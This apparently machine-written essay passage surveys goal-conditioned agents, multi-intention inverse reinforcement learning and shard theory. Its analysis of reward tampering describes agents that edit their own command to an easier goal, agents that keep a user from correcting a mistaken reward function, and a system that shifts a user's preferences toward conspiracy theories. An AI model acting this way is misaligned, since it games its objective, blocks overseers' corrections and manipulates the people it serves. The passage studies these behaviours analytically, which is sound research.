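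The context may also vary within a run. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) assigns a context to each state and infers the assignment from a few expert demonstrations. This is closer to a chat model's situation, since a user can change the subject or the instructions mid-conversation.

### Many goals, or the one goal of obeying

We can say that a goal-conditioned agent has many goals and pursues whichever one it receives. We can also say that it has only one goal, which is to achieve whatever it has been commanded to do. Let $g_t$ be the command at step $t$. An agent with the one goal of obeying maximises the first of these sums, and an agent that has adopted its original command as its goal maximises the second:

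$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_{g_t}(s_t,a_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_t \gamma^t\, r_{g_0}(s_t,a_t).$$

If the command never changes, $g_t = g_0$ throughout, and the two sums are equal whatever the agent does. We therefore can't use an experiment with a constant command to determine which description is right.

Scoring each step by the command in force at the time can favor different behavior from scoring every step by the initial command once the command changes, even if the agent has no influence over it. Suppose a robot has to build a shelf this morning and can predict that someone will tell it to paint the floor at noon. It has a reason to keep the floor clear while it works on the shelf if it scores each step by the current command, but not if it scores the whole day by the morning's command.

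### When the agent can change its own command

The difference is larger if the agent can change the command. Suppose an agent reads its command from a screen that it can edit. It succeeds at goal A with probability 0.9 and at goal B with probability 0.4, and a success counts as 1. The screen shows B. The agent can start work on B, or it can change the screen to A and work on that.

An agent that maximises the chance of achieving the current command compares its 0.4 chance of achieving B with its 0.9 chance of achieving A, and switches to A. An agent that judges the future by B instead compares how likely B is in each case. B has a 0.4 chance if the agent leaves the screen alone, but would come about only by accident if it switched, because it would then be working on A.

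The value function in *Universal Value Density Estimation* allows the policy to follow one goal while the reward scores another. In its notation, $V_B^A$ is the expected score on B of an agent that pursues A. Suppose $V_A^A = 0.9$, $V_B^B = 0.4$, and pursuing A never brings about B, so $V_B^A = 0$. An agent that wants to achieve its current command, whichever it is, compares $V_A^A = 0.9$ with $V_B^B = 0.4$. An agent that judges by B compares $V_B^A = 0$ with $V_B^B = 0.4$.

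The switch can be worth making even when it takes time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that wants to achieve the current command would still edit the screen if this delayed its work by seven steps, since $0.9 \times 0.9^7 \approx 0.43$, but not if the delay were eight steps.

The result also depends on how we weigh one goal against another. If success at B counted as 3, working on B would be worth 1.2 on average, and neither agent would switch. While someone else sets the command, that factor of 3 doesn't affect behaviour, just as multiplying all of Damien Kross's rewards by a hundred wouldn't. It can affect behaviour once the agent chooses its own command. Someone who builds an agent to follow commands therefore also sets the relative weights of those commands, even if they never expected the agent to compare them.

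Ordinary goal-conditioned training gives no evidence about which of these two agents it has produced. The goal stays the same for the whole run and the agent can't edit it, so both agents do equally well. If training included a screen that the agent could edit, and the reward depended on the goal on the screen, training would reinforce switching the goal.

### Agents that judge plans by their present goal

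In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study the same choice for an agent that can alter its own reward function. A standard agent adds up the rewards it will receive, each given by the reward function in force at that step, so it may gain by changing the function to one that is easier to satisfy. The alternative, which they credit to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to evaluate every future state with its current reward function.

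This still leaves open what the agent assumes about its own later behaviour. It may take into account that a different reward function would lead it to act differently, which gives it a reason to protect its present one, just as the agent that judged by B had a reason to leave the screen alone. Or it may plan as if it would keep pursuing its present goal whatever happened to the reward function, in which case it gains nothing by changing the function or by stopping anyone else from changing it.

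Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. The agent can correct the mistake by passing the user's square, or it can step on other squares that change the rewards directly.

| How the agent evaluates its plans | With B on the screen | With rocks and diamonds |
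|---|---|---|
| By the reward function in force at each step | Switches to A | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| By its present reward function, allowing for changes in its later behaviour | Keeps B and protects it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present reward function, ignoring such changes | Has no reason to switch or to resist a switch | Passes the user, then collects diamonds |

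An agent that judges by its present goal won't replace a hard instruction with an easy one, but if it takes into account changes in its later behaviour, it may also keep the user from correcting a mistake. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between an agent that takes these changes into account and one that ignores them depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. An agent that ignores them may waste effort by pushing rocks into the goal area for a while and then having to clear them out again.

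Their results rest on assumptions that a written command could easily break. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the screen, an agent might change what the screen shows to win their cooperation. The learning algorithm may also matter. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may lead an agent to account for changes in its later behaviour. Q-learning, which learns from the best available next action, may lead it to ignore those changes.

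The input that changes may also be a person's preferences instead of a line on a screen. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories but would want more of them once he believed in them. The first exposure scores −100 by his present preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple class of cases with two reward functions and a one-way switch. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the switch. In the screen example, an agent with a long series of tasks gains 0.5 per task by switching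 to A, so its total gain eventually exceeds any fixed penalty for switching.

Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences isn't a complete solution either. If he already believes the theories when the system learns what he wants, the system will keep him believing them, even if he later has doubts. Carroll and colleagues add that including the person's preferences in the state doesn't settle which of them should count. The same is true of commands, since we can write a reward function over states that include the screen, but we still have to decide whether B is worth anything after the screen has changed to A.

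### Testing whether an agent uses its goal

All this assumes that an agent acts on the goal it receives. It might instead ignore the goal and do whatever usually comes next in a familiar place. We can test this by changing only the goal.

In *EVOKE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on the small language model Qwen2.5-3B in ALFWorld, a collection of text-based household tasks. They first trained the model to imitate 16,247 steps from successful demonstrations. Each demonstration has a single goal, so the model can often produce the right action by learning what usually follows in that situation. They illustrate the problem with a checkout page, where an agent should place the order if the goal is to buy now and go back to the cart if the goal is to revise the selection. An agent trained only on purchases could learn to place the order regardless of the goal.

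The test used 812 pairs of goals in games that the model had not trained on. Both goals in a pair were achievable from the same state, but no available action advanced both. The state, history and list of actions were identical within each pair. The model solved a pair only if its top choice advanced the given goal both times, which random choice achieves in 0.3% of pairs.

After the imitation training, the model solved 19.5% of pairs. It made a good choice in 55.4% of individual decisions, so it would have solved about 31% of pairs if success on one goal had been unrelated to success on the other. The lower figure suggests that the model often made much the same choice for both goals, which was right for only one of them. More than half of its errors were habitual, meaning that the action it chose would have been correct for the other goal.

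The model apparently had the information it needed to choose better actions, but it often failed to combine that information with the goal. Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations to predict what an action would do, such as whether the agent would end up holding the target object. The classifiers were more than 97% accurate even when the same action had different results in different situations. They were just as accurate on the model before any household training.

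EVOKE, their method for correcting this, stops the agent at states it has reached by itself, assigns alternative goals, and tries out candidate actions from the same state. A larger language model labels the actions that advance each goal. EVOKE then trains the agent to rank those actions above the others, especially wrong actions that the agent favours. For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained one copy of the model further on the original goals only, and trained another to imitate good actions for the alternative goals without ranking them. Several figures in the first two columns below come from adding or subtracting the differences they report.

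| Training | Pairs solved | Habitual errors, share of decisions | Success in new games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 19.5% | 23.3% | 60.4% |
| Extra practice on original goals | 24.4% | 13.3% | 85.9% |
| Imitating good actions for alternative goals | 43.6% | 10.7% | 84.3% |
| EVOKE | 46.8% | 6.4% | 91.8% |

Extra practice on the original goals raised success in new games by 25 points, but the share of pairs the model solved rose by only about 5 points. Its share of good individual decisions didn't change, so other mistakes had replaced the habitual ones. An agent can therefore complete most of its tasks while making little use of its goal when the goal matters. Both methods that included alternative goals more than doubled the number of pairs solved, so most of that improvement came from varying the goal at a fixed state. Ranking added 3.2 points, with a confidence interval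 that barely excludes zero.

Even after EVOKE, the model failed more than half of the pairs. The test covered only one small model in one kind of environment, and a larger model might do much better. But the result is a good reason not to assume that an agent has a goal-conditioned policy just because its prompt contains a goal. The result also doesn't show why the model made these errors. A model that chooses the action for the other goal may be following a habit, or it may prefer that goal and be disregarding the command.

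### Instructions, personas and preferences that remain

The description works best for explicit instructions, where someone can say what counts as success and then change the instruction. It also makes testable predictions about some of the questions that the courier's ordinary trips left open. If someone swaps a red label for a blue one after the first door, a courier whose policy depends only on its location and current label should turn right at the second door. If its usual corridor is blocked, it should look for another route, whichever label it has. If it was trained on many labels that follow a clear system, it should be able to handle a new label that fits the system.

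Personas fit this approach less well because nobody wrote a reward function for Damien Kross. We could take the utilities that fit Gemma's choices under the Kross prompt and call them $r_g$, but that would only redescribe choices we had already observed. To make predictions, we would need a rule that turns a persona's description into preferences and also works for personas we hadn't used to find the rule. Contextual IRL does this for patients, but it starts from a short list of measurements for each patient. It isn't obvious what the equivalent list would be for a character, or whether a half-cruel, half-kind character's preferences would be the average of a cruel character's and a kind one's.

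An agent may also have preferences that remain in place whatever the instruction. The simplest way to represent them is to add a reward $r_0$ that is the same under every command:

$$R(s,a \mid g) = r_g(s,a) + \lambda\, r_0(s,a).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the permanent preference. Suppose $r_0$ gives 1 for achieving A, and the agent can pursue only one goal. Under command B, pursuing B is worth 0.4 and pursuing A is worth $0.9\lambda$, so the agent will pursue A if $\lambda$ is above about 0.44. It doesn't need to edit the screen, which still shows B. An observer who assumed that the agent's goal was always its current command would attribute this to incompetence at B. To find the preference for A, the observer would have to compare the agent's behaviour under several commands and check whether it tends to pursue A under all of them.

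## Treating behaviour as a mixture of several goals

To find a preference that persists under every command, an observer has to know what the commands were. Often the observer can't see what sets the agent's goal. They might have a log of the courier's routes with no record of the labels, or a recording of a mouse in a maze without knowing when it was thirsty. Modelling the behaviour as a mixture of objectives suits such cases, but the observer then has to infer both the reward functions and when each was active from the behaviour alone.

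Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, call the formal version a hidden-intention Markov decision process:

$$\langle \mathcal{Z}, S, A, P, \{r_z\}_{z \in \mathcal{Z}}, \gamma \rangle.$$

The states $S$, actions $A$, transition probabilities $P$ and discount $\gamma$ are those of an ordinary decision process. The finite set $\mathcal{Z}$ contains the intentions, and each intention $z$ has its own reward function $r_z(s,a)$. At step $t$ the agent has intention $z_t$ and acts on $r_{z_t}$. It also receives an observation $\varphi_t$, which may contain more or less than the state. The definition doesn't specify how observations affect the intention, so each method has to add its own rule for switching intentions. "Intention" is only a name for the active reward function and implies nothing about the agent's psychology.

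Unlike in a contextual decision process, only the reward changes here, and actions have the same effects throughout. The courier has two intentions, going left and going right, and its label determines which one it follows.

### The courier with its label hidden

Suppose an observer has the courier's routes from many trips but not the labels, which were red on half the trips and blue on the other half. We can score a description of the courier's behaviour by the probability it gives to the observed routes. An outcome with probability $p$ scores $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a lower score means a better prediction.

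A single reward function that leaves out the label gives a fixed chance of turning left at each door, regardless of what the courier did at the other. The courier turns left half the time at each door, so the best fit is a 50% chance at both. Each of the four routes then has a probability of 1/4, and encoding a trip takes 2 bits. Half of the probability goes to left-right and right-left, which never occur. A mixture of two goals gives left-left and right-right a probability of 1/2 each, so encoding a trip takes 1 bit. An observer who could see the label would know the route in advance and need 0 bits.

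Real agents are noisier. Suppose the courier follows its label's rule with probability 0.9 at each door, as a Boltzmann courier does if the right turn is worth 1, the wrong turn is worth 0 and $\beta$ is about 2.2. If the observer sees it turn left at the first door, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{red} \mid L) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

The chance of a second left turn is then $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. After two left turns, the probability that the label is red is 98.8%. After a left and a right, it is 50% again.

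| Description | Bits per trip, rule always followed | Bits per trip, rule followed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function without the label | 2 | 2 |
| Mixture of two goals, label hidden | 1 | 1.68 |
| Label visible | 0 | 0.94 |

Noise shrinks the mixture's advantage from 1 bit per trip to about a third of a bit, so an observer would need many more trips to be confident that a noisy courier has two goals.

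### Switching between episodes and within them

The courier keeps the same goal for a whole trip. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, make the same assumption about their agents and sort whole trajectories into clusters, each with its own reward function. In one test, on a grid with puddles, five routes came from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The method assigned the clear cases correctly and divided the ambiguous ones between clusters.

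In another experiment, one person drove a simulated car in the style of four different drivers. One driver, for instance, avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road, while another hit every car but stayed on the road. This resembles the persona case because one person produced all the behaviour and the goals belonged to the roles. Given a short sample of new driving, the method used clusters from the earlier drives to outperform both a learner that had only the new sample and one that pooled all the drives as if they came from one driver.

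To act on behalf of a driver whose goal is uncertain, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues average the clusters' reward functions, weighted by each cluster's probability. If the courier's rewards are +1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one, then after one left turn the average for going left again is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so a helper should go left. Before the first turn the average is zero, so the helper has no reason to prefer either direction. The averaged reward is a sensible guide for the helper, even though it doesn't describe the courier.

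Clustering whole trajectories fails if the goal changes partway through, as when a mouse drinks and then heads home. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward drift over time:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s).$$

Each $u_k$ is a "goal map" that assigns a reward to every location. For example, one map assigns a high reward to the water port. The weights $\alpha_{k,t}$ change by small random steps, on the assumption that thirst and tiredness build up slowly compared with individual decisions. At a given moment, the mouse's reward may be a blend of the water and home maps.

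Other methods make the change abrupt. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) use a Markov chain, in which the chance of switching to another intention depends only on the current one. They compared their method, HIQL, with a drifting-reward model on a simulated agent that changed its goal suddenly, often after running into a barrier. HIQL recovered the timing of the changes almost exactly, while the drifting-reward model overestimated the probability of giving up in the early part of the episode and underestimated it later. The comparison is a fair test of whether each method can find sudden switches, but it can't show that real agents switch suddenly. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies HIQL to people playing repeated public goods games, in which players decide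 how much to contribute to a shared pot.

In a Markov chain, the chance of switching intentions depends only on the current intention, so a thirsty mouse is as likely to lose interest in water before a long drink as after one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SWIRL, a method that lets the chance of switching also depend on the mouse's location. A mouse still near the water port has probably just drunk and may turn to something else, while one far away may be getting thirsty again. SWIRL's rewards can also depend on the last few locations. It does this through state augmentation, which treats each sequence of recent locations as a separate state, so the number of states grows quickly. Sheng and colleagues point out that tracking two locations in a maze with 127 of them requires 16,129 states.

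Their own method, PRISM, uses a recurrent neural network that processes observations one at a time and updates an internal summary of them, so nobody has to decide in advance how far back the relevant history goes. At each step the network outputs a weight $f_\theta(\varphi_t)_k$ for every intention $k$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters.

### Finding the goals and the switch together

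If we knew which intention was active at each step, we could run ordinary IRL on each intention's steps. If we knew the reward functions, we could work out which intention probably produced each step. Usually we know neither. Expectation-maximisation (EM) gets around this by alternating between the two problems:

1. Start with arbitrary reward functions and an arbitrary switch.
2. For each step or trajectory, compute the probability that each intention produced it. These probabilities are called responsibilities.
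3. Refit the switch and the reward functions, counting each piece of data towards each intention in proportion to its responsibility.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the description stops improving.

We can work this through for a courier that always obeys its hidden label. We start with two equally common intentions that differ slightly, one turning left with probability 0.6 at each door and the other with probability 0.4. A left-left trip has probability 0.36 under the first intention and 0.16 under the second, so the first intention's responsibility for that trip is $0.36/0.52 \approx 0.69$. For a right-right trip it is 0.31. When we refit the first intention to the trips weighted by these responsibilities, its probability of turning left rises to 0.69. Three more rounds raise it to 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998, while the other intention moves equally far towards always turning right.

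If both intentions had started at 0.5, every responsibility would have been 0.5 and nothing would have changed. EM can settle on a poor answer, so researchers typically start it from random values to break such ties.

PRISM computes a responsibility for each step $i$ by combining the switch's weight with how well the intention accounts for the action:

$$w_{i,k} = \frac{1}{Z_i}\; f_\theta(\varphi_i)_k \times \pi_{r_k}(a_i \mid s_i).$$

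Here $w_{i,k}$ is the responsibility of intention $k$ for step $i$, and $\pi_{r_k}$ is the Boltzmann policy for the current guess at reward $r_k$. $Z_i$ is the sum of these products over all $K$ intentions, so the responsibilities for each step add up to 1. For the noisy courier at the first door, a switch that gives each intention a weight of 0.5 makes red's responsibility 0.9 after a left turn, as before. If the network uses that 0.9 as red's weight at the second door, another left turn raises red's responsibility to 0.988.

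Refitting is easy because the logarithm turns a product into a sum. The responsibilities stay constant during this step. The quantity to maximise, averaged over trajectories, is

$$\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k} \log f_\theta(\varphi_i)_k \;+\; \sum_k \sum_i w_{i,k} \log \pi_{r_k}(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The first sum involves only the switch, and each reward function appears in only one term of the second. Sheng and colleagues prove that the problem separates exactly into one subproblem for the switch and one for each intention. Each intention's subproblem is ordinary IRL with a single reward function and weighted data.

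PRISM and HIQL can both solve that problem directly when the effects of actions are known. As in the earlier construction for chat models, the logs of the action probabilities give the gaps between action values, and solving linear equations turns these gaps into rewards.

The methods differ in how they use later evidence. HIQL passes information forwards and backwards along the chain of intentions, so a second left turn would raise its estimate that the first turn was also made under red. PRISM treats the intentions at different steps as independent given the observations. With a recurrent switch, which summarises only the past, its estimate for the first door would stay at 0.9. However, PRISM's computation grows linearly with the number of intentions, while HIQL's grows quadratically.

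### Results for simulated agents, mice and robot arms

Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated agent whose goal-switching rule they had written. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid, heading either for the far corner or back to its starting point. A hidden counter goes up by one whenever the agent hits a barrier. The agent's chance of switching goals is 15% times the count, up to 90%, and the counter resets after a switch. A Markov chain over the two intentions can't represent this rule because its states don't include the count.

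They generated 1,024 trajectories, then repeatedly fitted the models to four-fifths of the trajectories and tested them on the rest. PRISM predicted the held-out trajectories best, with HIQL close behind. The table below shows how much value the recovered behaviour would lose under each of the agent's true goals, so lower is better.

| Method | Heading for the corner | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two intentions | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
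| HIQL, two intentions | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| One reward function | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |

The single reward function did best on one goal and worse than both mixtures on the other. It may have fitted the more common behaviour and treated the rest as noise. PRISM's advantage over HIQL is small relative to the spread between test runs, even though Sheng and colleagues designed the environment so that a memoryless switch would fail.

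The second test used recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored a dark labyrinth of 127 locations for seven hours. A port at one dead end gave water at most once every 90 seconds. PRISM found three intentions. The first one's policy led to the water, the second's led back to the entrance, and the third was a less decisive pattern that Sheng and colleagues call exploring. PRISM's log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, against −0.73 for SWIRL and −0.87 for a version of PRISM with one reward function. If these are natural logarithms per step, as their size suggests, the models gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of about 52%, 48% and 42%.

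I would not read the gap between PRISM and SWIRL as a pure gain in foresight.

PRISM's switching network receives the current action as well as the current location, so it can favour whichever intention makes that action likely. Suppose a courier tosses a coin at each door to decide which way to turn. A switch that receives "left" as an input could put all its weight on a left-turning intention, and the combined model would then give the turn a probability of 1, even though the coin decided it. If the held-out score uses the switch in this way, part of the score comes from giving the model the action it is supposed to predict. In the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues penalised rapid changes of intention, which should limit the effect without removing it.

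The result also depends on the type of network used as the switch. With a Transformer instead of a recurrent network, three intentions scored −0.87, the same as one reward function, because more reward functions don't help if the switch can't learn when to use them.

For the third test, Sheng and colleagues used BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of robot arms handling objects. They sorted the camera images into 2,048 visual states and the arm's movements into 32 types of action. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments. Sheng and colleagues suggest that artificial agents, like biological ones, switch between discrete goals. But human operators controlled the arms remotely, so any intentions in the data are the operators'. The experiment is evidence that the method can handle images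 and robot movements, but not that trained policies switch between goals.

Even the operators may not have a separate goal for each phase. Someone who wants a cup on a shelf has to reach for the cup, grip it and carry it. A single reward for getting the cup onto the shelf would produce all three phases, if the state includes where the cup is and whether the gripper is holding it.

### How many goals to allow

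The researcher usually has to choose the number of intentions before fitting the model. We might hope to try several numbers and keep the one that best predicts held-out data, but PRISM's predictions kept improving up to the largest number tested:

| Intentions | Held-out log-likelihood, mice | Held-out log-likelihood, robot arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
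| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

Sheng and colleagues chose three intentions for the mice partly because the gains from adding more became smaller from four onwards. They also wanted to compare their results with SWIRL's, and they reasoned that the task has two obvious events, visiting the water and going home, which leaves exploration as the third intention. For the robot arms, where the gains showed no sign of levelling off, they chose four because the segments became too short to interpret with five or more. These choices are reasonable for a readable summary, but they depend on what the researchers expected to find and could name.

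Other methods give different numbers of goals for thirsty mice from the same labyrinth study. Zhu and colleagues selected two intentions, which they named "thirsty" and "tired", using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises each extra parameter. Ashwood and colleagues also described these mice with two goal maps, one for water and one for home. The research groups divided the recordings into trajectories differently, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the number of goals a mouse has doesn't depend on how its recording is divided.

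The number of goals can be hard to recover even from simulated data, where the true number is known. When Ashwood and colleagues generated behaviour from two goal maps, models with two and three maps predicted held-out data equally well. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues got a clearer result in the puddle grid, where they allowed five clusters and found two distinct policies plus three copies. Their experts had clearly different goals and kept them for the whole route, which makes surplus clusters easy to spot.

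An extra intention can improve predictions because the state leaves out relevant information. Suppose a mouse has a single goal but avoids the corridor it has just come from. If the state records only its location, the mouse will turn different ways at the same junction on different visits. Two reward functions will fit this behaviour better than one, although the mouse's goal hasn't changed.

Some methods infer the number of goals along with everything else. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, use a Dirichlet process, and *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the closely related Chinese restaurant process. In the standard Chinese restaurant process, each new trajectory joins an existing cluster with a probability proportional to the cluster's size, or starts a new one with a probability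 proportional to a constant $\alpha$. After nine trajectories, the prior chance that the tenth starts a new cluster is $\alpha/(9+\alpha)$, or 10% if $\alpha = 1$ and 53% if $\alpha = 10$. The data then revise these probabilities, but the inferred number of goals can still depend on $\alpha$ when there is little data. Zhu and colleagues also warn that models of this kind often create redundant intentions and switch rapidly between them. They prefer to let researchers set the number based on how finely they want to distinguish intentions.

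No method can count a goal that was never active in the recorded episodes. If an agent has a second goal that governs a random 1% of episodes, there is a 37% chance that it never appears in 100 test episodes, and it takes about 300 episodes to reduce that chance to 5%. If only a particular prompt activates the goal, running more tests without that prompt won't reveal it.

### One goal with a memory

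Another description predicts the courier's ordinary routes exactly as well as the mixture does. Suppose the earlier courier, which was rewarded for turning the same way at both doors, picks its first turn at random and repeats it 82% of the time. It then goes left-left on 41% of trips, right-right on 41%, left-right on 9%, and right-left on 9%. The noisy courier with a hidden label produces the same percentages, so both descriptions need 1.68 bits per trip, however many trips we record.

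This matters for PRISM because its switch can respond to anything in the history. The simulated agent with the hidden counter has two goals because its designers wrote two policies, but one could also write a single reward function that depends on the history, with reaching the corner worth less after several collisions. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer such rewards from behaviour as reward machines, which track past events with a small set of internal states. The choice between PRISM and a reward machine therefore determines whether an analysis finds several goals and a switch or a single goal that depends on the history.

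In the mouse experiment, a single goal could easily be mistaken for two. The port gives water only once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that wanted only water would have no reason to wait beside it after drinking, and might wander off and come back later. If we used a model whose state contains only the mouse's location, we could interpret this as thirst giving way to curiosity. To test whether the mouse has a separate goal of exploring, we could make the port deliver water continuously, or fill the mouse's stomach before it enters the maze. Continuous water should keep a mouse with one goal at the port until it has had enough, and a full stomach should stop the trips to the port but leave any separate interest in exploring.

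A network that only predicts text raises the same difficulty. If we train one on the routes of noisy couriers with the labels hidden, it should learn to follow a first left turn with another left 82% of the time. If it generates its own first turn, it will usually continue in the same direction, as though it had adopted the red courier's goal. We could describe this as choosing between characters, as the persona selection model does for chat models, or as continuing a sequence in the most likely way.

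### Whether the components are goals

Each component of the mixture still assumes that the agent pursues its active goal almost optimally, with only Boltzmann noise. This assumption rules out little when the reward can take any value for each state and action, because we can then find rewards to match almost any set of action probabilities, as with the single reward function for a chat model. HIQL and PRISM infer rewards from the action frequencies for each intention, so a mixture of arbitrary habits would predict the same recordings equally well.

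Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows that a component may hardly resemble a goal. Nine mice chose repeatedly between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the working spout changed once a mouse was choosing well. HIQL with three intentions found one that the researchers call "exploitation", in which the mouse stays with a spout that has just given water and leaves one that hasn't. In the second, "disengaged", the mouse tends to stay after a success but picks at random after a failure. In the third, "exploration", it tends to change spouts whether or not the last choice succeeded.

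The mice chose correctly 86% of the time when exploiting, 64% when disengaged and 56% when exploring. The model gives each pattern its own reward function, but a mouse might want water throughout and vary only in how it searches or how attentive it is. It is also odd to describe choosing at random after a failure as near-optimal pursuit of a goal.

Restricting the rewards makes the claim more substantial. Ashwood and colleagues let each goal map depend only on location, so a map has to explain the mouse's turns throughout the maze by how attractive each place is. Such a map generally could not fit a list of unrelated habits. A reward function should also help when the environment changes. If somebody blocked the usual corridor, for example, we could use the water map to compute a new best route. Sheng and colleagues cite this transfer as an advantage of recovering rewards, but they don't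 change the environment after fitting the model in any of their three experiments.

HIQL and PRISM also assume that the agent judges its plans by its present goal and ignores the possibility that the goal will change. They compute the value of each action as if the active reward function would stay active forever. A mouse that drank extra because it knew it would soon go home would violate this assumption, and so would an agent that tried to keep its switch from flipping. Such behaviour would have to be modelled as noise or as another intention, and an observer who relied on either method would not expect an agent to interfere with the switch.

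## Learned values as contextual heuristics

If a mixture of arbitrary habits can predict an agent's behaviour as well as a mixture of goals can, we may be able to describe the agent by its contextual heuristics alone, without reward functions. On this view, training leaves a network with many computations, each triggered by particular inputs, and none of them has to represent an overall goal.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out the best-known version, shard theory, in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), starting with how it applies to people. A summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of someone whose reward centre activates when a friend smiles. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, so those thoughts come more easily in similar situations. Pope and Turner call the resulting influence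 on decisions a shard.

### From rewards to heuristics

The argument for artificial agents starts with what a reward does to a network. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms use a policy gradient, which in its simplest form changes the network's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the change, and $A$ is how much better the outcome was than expected. When $A$ is positive, the change makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$ by strengthening the computations that favoured it.

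Those computations depended on the inputs present at the time. Suppose the courier's chance of going left is $1/(1+e^{-w})$, where $w$ is the sum of a weight for the label's colour and a weight for the wall's material. All the weights start at zero, so the courier goes left half the time. On its first trip, the label is red and the wall is brick, and the courier goes left and gets a reward. With $\eta = 1$ and $A = 1$, the rule adds 0.5 to each of the weights for red and brick. The weights for blue and wood stay at zero because those inputs were absent.

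Later behaviour therefore depends on how closely the present situation resembles those that preceded past rewards. The courier now goes left 73% of the time with a red label and a brick wall, 62% of the time with only one of the two, and 50% of the time with neither. The wall may have had nothing to do with the reward, but only further trips can correct its weight. In a deep network, resemblance depends on features the network has learned, so it is much harder to predict which situations will count as similar.

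None of these steps requires the agent to represent the reward or want it. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* considers what would happen if developers replaced the reward function with one that never rewards anything. With some algorithms, the policy would stop changing, so the agent would keep behaving as before.

David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) gives the example of a baby who gets a lollipop onto his tongue. The brain's built-in reward circuits can't identify which computation deserves the credit, so they might strengthen everything that became active in the last 30 seconds, including reaching for a bright red disc and random twitches. Later rewards keep strengthening the reaching, but not the twitches, because only the reaching reliably leads to sugar. They also strengthen crying if it brings a lollipop within reach, and crying and reaching can then link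 up into a longer sequence. Udell expects a simple learner to end up with many rough stand-ins for reward, because in a varied environment many things are slightly useful for getting it.

### How heuristics differ from a mixture of goals

Each component of a mixture has a reward function, so it ranks outcomes and can guide a search for a new route. A heuristic only has to connect an input to an action, so "left on red" doesn't determine whether the courier would rather deliver the parcel late or drop it. Qwen2.5-3B's habitual errors in the EVOKE test, where it chose the right action for the wrong goal, may have come from heuristics like this.

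Several heuristics can also act at once, whereas the mixtures fitted to the courier had one goal in charge at a time. *Disentangling* describes a simple way this could work. Each active computation adds to the scores of the actions it favours, and the network turns the totals into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i g_i(x)\, b_i(a,x)\right).$$

The term $g_i(x)$ measures how strongly context $x$ activates heuristic $i$, and $b_i(a,x)$ how much that heuristic favours action $a$. Researchers often say that heuristics "bid" for actions, but a heuristic can do this without wanting anything or knowing that other heuristics exist.

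Suppose one heuristic scores left 3, straight on 2 and right 0, while another scores left 0, straight on 2 and right 3. If a hidden switch activates one of the two at random, the agent goes left 37% of the time, right 37% and straight on 26%. If both are fully active and their scores add up, it goes straight on 58% of the time, although neither heuristic scores that option highest. The drifting goal maps that Ashwood and colleagues fitted to mouse behaviour add up in a similar way, but each map ranks places in the maze, whereas a heuristic's scores needn't correspond to any ranking of places or outcomes.

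Shard theory covers more than simple reflexes. Udell describes the smallest shards as automatic sequences of behaviour and the largest as able to draw on detailed models of the world. *Disentangling* sets out a more ambitious version, in which a shard favours plans that the agent predicts will lead to certain states. Such a shard ranks outcomes, at least while it is active, and is hard to distinguish from a goal that certain contexts trigger. Evidence that an agent has shards therefore doesn't necessarily show that it lacks goals.

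### A mouse trained to find cheese in one corner
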